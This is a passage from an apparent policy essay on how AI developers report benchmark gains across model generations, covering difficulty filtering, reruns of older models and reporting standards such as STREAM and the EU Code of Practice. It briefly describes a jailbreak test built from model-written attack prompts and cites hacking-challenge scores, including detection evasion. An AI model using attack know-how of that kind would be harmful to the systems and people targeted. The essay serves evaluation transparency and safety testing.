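OpenAI already does the first item on the list, retesting older models on its current AI research suite, but it gives only an average for the 41 debugging tasks. It is more open about selection in some of its safety tests. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports how safely its models respond to a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI explains that it built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, because an earlier set had become relatively saturated. It also states that the error rates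 don't represent ordinary traffic.

This is a model-failure filter, and the explanation includes a warning to expect low scores from older models. It omits which models OpenAI used and how often each had to fail, so readers can't estimate how much of Astra's lead comes from the selection.

The card's test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training) has the same feature. OpenAI had other models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that supplied none of Astra's training data. That tests whether Astra learned more than the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. Testing Sol on a second set of prompts, written to defeat Astra, would show how large that disadvantage is.

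OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare older published scores directly with new ones. When it updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, after Astra's release, it added Astra's results on the new versions to that model's card, so a later model's scores on those versions will have a proper baseline.

Irregular publishes scores by difficulty for FrontierCyber, its set of hacking challenges. The challenges aren't AI research tasks, but their scores show the uses and limits of such a breakdown. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates behind the 34 challenges that Sol solved and the 86 that Astra solved, out of 226.

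| Predicted difficulty | Sol | Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | none |

Astra gained 23 points overall, but that figure doesn't show how uneven the improvement was. Astra gained most on the easy challenges and made no measurable progress on the elite ones.

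The middle of the scale is harder to interpret, because Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. If the labels measured what makes a challenge difficult for these models, success should fall from each group to the next. People may have predicted difficulty from features that matter less to a model, or the groups may differ by chance. In either case, the label alone doesn't make the gain on hard challenges more impressive than the gain on medium ones. A developer that publishes difficulty labels should also say how it assigned them and whether earlier models' results agreed with them.

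Developers who report percentages by group would also have to disclose the group sizes. Sol solved at most about 17% of any group, so its 34 successes imply at least 195 challenges outside the elite group and at most 31 inside it. A model that solves no elite challenges could still have a pass rate of up to 35% on challenges of that kind if the group contains seven, or up to about 10% if it contains 30.

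Irregular also reports that Astra solved one long attack scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the earlier models tried. On a set of smaller exercises, Astra averaged 100% in attacks on simulated networks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol. In evading detection, it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. A single average for the whole set would not have shown that evasion barely changed.

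### What reporting standards ask about task selection

The most specific request comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) with 28 criteria for how developers should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues expect that it would be relatively straightforward to extend the standard to AI self-improvement.

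For task selection, McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state how many items the developer used. If those items came from a longer test, full credit also requires the original test's size and how the developer chose the subset, for instance at random or by certain criteria. One reason they give is difficulty filtering, since choosing unusually difficult items may set the bar too high. They also ask for an example item and, for full credit, whether its difficulty is typical. Their model answer places its example at the 54th percentile.

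The rule about subsets has a gap. Suppose a developer collects 400 research bugs, drops the easy ones and calls the remaining 41 its test. Because the 400 bugs were only candidates for the test, the developer could seemingly report just the 41 items and receive full credit. Extending the rule to candidate pools would close the gap and add one sentence to a model report.

Several other STREAM criteria overlap with the list above, covering the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and quality control. Another requires developers to report whether they decided what a given score would mean before or after running the test, which is close to reporting the date of the filter. But McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to judge one model's abilities, and its checklist has no item for an older model's rerun or for task-level results. STREAM does require all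 the information to be in a single document, so a reader would not have to find two system cards to notice that an older model's score had changed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers that follow the code must write a report on each model for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, describe the tests and tasks, and explain how the developer scored them.

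The same measure requires a comparison of scores "across the model versions". The code's glossary uses "versions" for variants of one model, such as one with extra tools or fewer safeguards, so the requirement doesn't clearly include a comparison with the previous generation. The measure also doesn't mention how the developer selected its tasks, although a full description of the tests could reasonably include that.

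The code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. Five samples give a good idea of what the tasks are like but are too few to check their quality. If a tenth of the tasks in a large set are broken, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples comes from a broken one.

The public may see much less, because the European Commission requires developers to publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

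Guidance from 2026 is broader but mostly addresses other situations. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, advises outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends considering whether a test's range of difficulty suits its purpose, numbering each version, running several trials per item and keeping full logs. It leaves out how to build new tests and does not cover agent evaluations in depth, so it omits much of what developers do when they test AI research ability.

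One of its rules still applies to score gains. Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report scores on another. The International Network calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. If a developer tunes its scaffold for the newer model on the test tasks, that model gets an advantage that simply rerunning the older one won't reveal. A developer that reports using "the same tools" should therefore also say which tasks it used to tune them.

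ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to explain how they created and validated a dataset even when they can't release it. The post doesn't mention difficulty filters, but filtering is part of creating a dataset, so the request covers it. The post also asks for confidence intervals, warning that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not differ statistically because their intervals overlap. A paired comparison of task-level results is a better test than checking for overlap.

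In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments in early 2026 on draft guidance that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST technical report uses 22 models and three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate the difficulty of each item while calculating a model's score. A developer that used such a method could publish difficulty bands with little extra work.

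*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines scattered records into one format and flags how complete the documentation is and how comparable the scores are. When applied to 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results, it found systematic gaps in reporting. Such a system could easily include a flag for an undisclosed filter, so that readers would not have to notice the omission themselves.

### Leakage, secrecy, cost and small tests

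Developers have good reason to keep their test tasks private, since published tasks can end up in later models' training data. According to ISED, evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of a test. But none of the eight disclosures requires publishing a task. A detailed account of why certain tasks are broken would come closest to revealing them, but a developer can give the number and general type of faults instead.

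Trade secrets are a more serious problem for AI research than for most subjects. A task based on a bug from a developer's own experiments may contain its training code or reveal a method that competitors don't know about. Even a short task title could reveal too much. Developers can disclose the filter rule, the older model's score and the task counts without exposing secrets, and they can list the rest under anonymous task numbers. Difficulty bands can be as general as "less than a day" and "a day or more". The main remaining risk is embarrassment, because the disclosures might show that a gain was small.

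Most items on the list are facts the developer already has, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a developer could meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. But rerunning the older model on the AIRS-Bench tasks described earlier would take another 4,800 hours of GPU time. A developer that can't afford this could rerun the older model on a random half of the tasks and compare both models on that half. The estimated gain would be less precise but not biased.

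An audit of broken tasks can also start with a small sample. If reviewers check 30 tasks chosen at random from a large set and find six broken, they can estimate that 20% of the set is broken, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 37%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that 100% shouldn't be treated as the maximum score.

The objection about small tests has only a partial answer. If a developer splits 41 bugs into three bands of about 14, a score of 50% in one band has an interval from 27% to 73%, so few gains between generations would be large enough to detect. Setting tasks aside for tuning makes this worse. The International Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of tasks for the final score, which would leave between eight and 12 of the 41 bugs.

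With only 41 tasks, two bands are better than three, and task-level results with approximate human times would let readers avoid fixed bands altogether. If the developer keeps the tasks unchanged over several generations, readers can also follow the whole series instead of relying on one comparison. None of this adds information that the tasks don't contain, but a test's small size is no reason to withhold the breakdown, because an average over the same tasks hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

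### Review under confidentiality

If a developer can't publish something, an outside reviewer can inspect it and report the conclusion. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the model report.

Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public gets a summary. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators need adequate access to the model and must follow strict confidentiality rules. The European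 Commission adds that developers should include the evaluators' own reports where existing confidentiality agreements allow, and that the evaluators should keep control over what is published.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. Example tasks and main findings would be public, detailed evaluation methods would be shared within trusted networks, and private datasets would be disclosed confidentially. If the same tiers were applied to AI research, the filter rule could count as a detailed method and be withheld from the public. That would be too cautious, because revealing that a developer kept bugs its older model had failed to solve would not help anyone build a weapon.

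Some outside evaluators hold the test tasks themselves, rather than leaving them with the developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that handle images as well as text. This prevents leakage better than secrecy within the developer, because the people who train the model never see the test. But an outside evaluator that quietly drops the tasks older models solve will still enlarge gains just as a developer would, so the same eight disclosures apply to it.

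Confidential review has weaknesses of its own. Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and some depend on the developer for future work. ISED asks evaluators to disclose such relationships. Readers also have to accept a conclusion they can't check, and they would learn almost nothing about a five-point gain from a statement that a reviewer "examined the evaluation and found it sound."

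A useful statement from the reviewer would give the older model's score when rerun on the final set and the number of broken tasks in a random sample. The reviewer would read that sample without knowing which tasks either model had failed. To judge the filter, the reviewer would also need the tasks it removed. Someone who sees only the 41 bugs that remain can confirm that they are hard, but can't tell whether the developer dropped 100 others on which the newer model had done worse than the older one.
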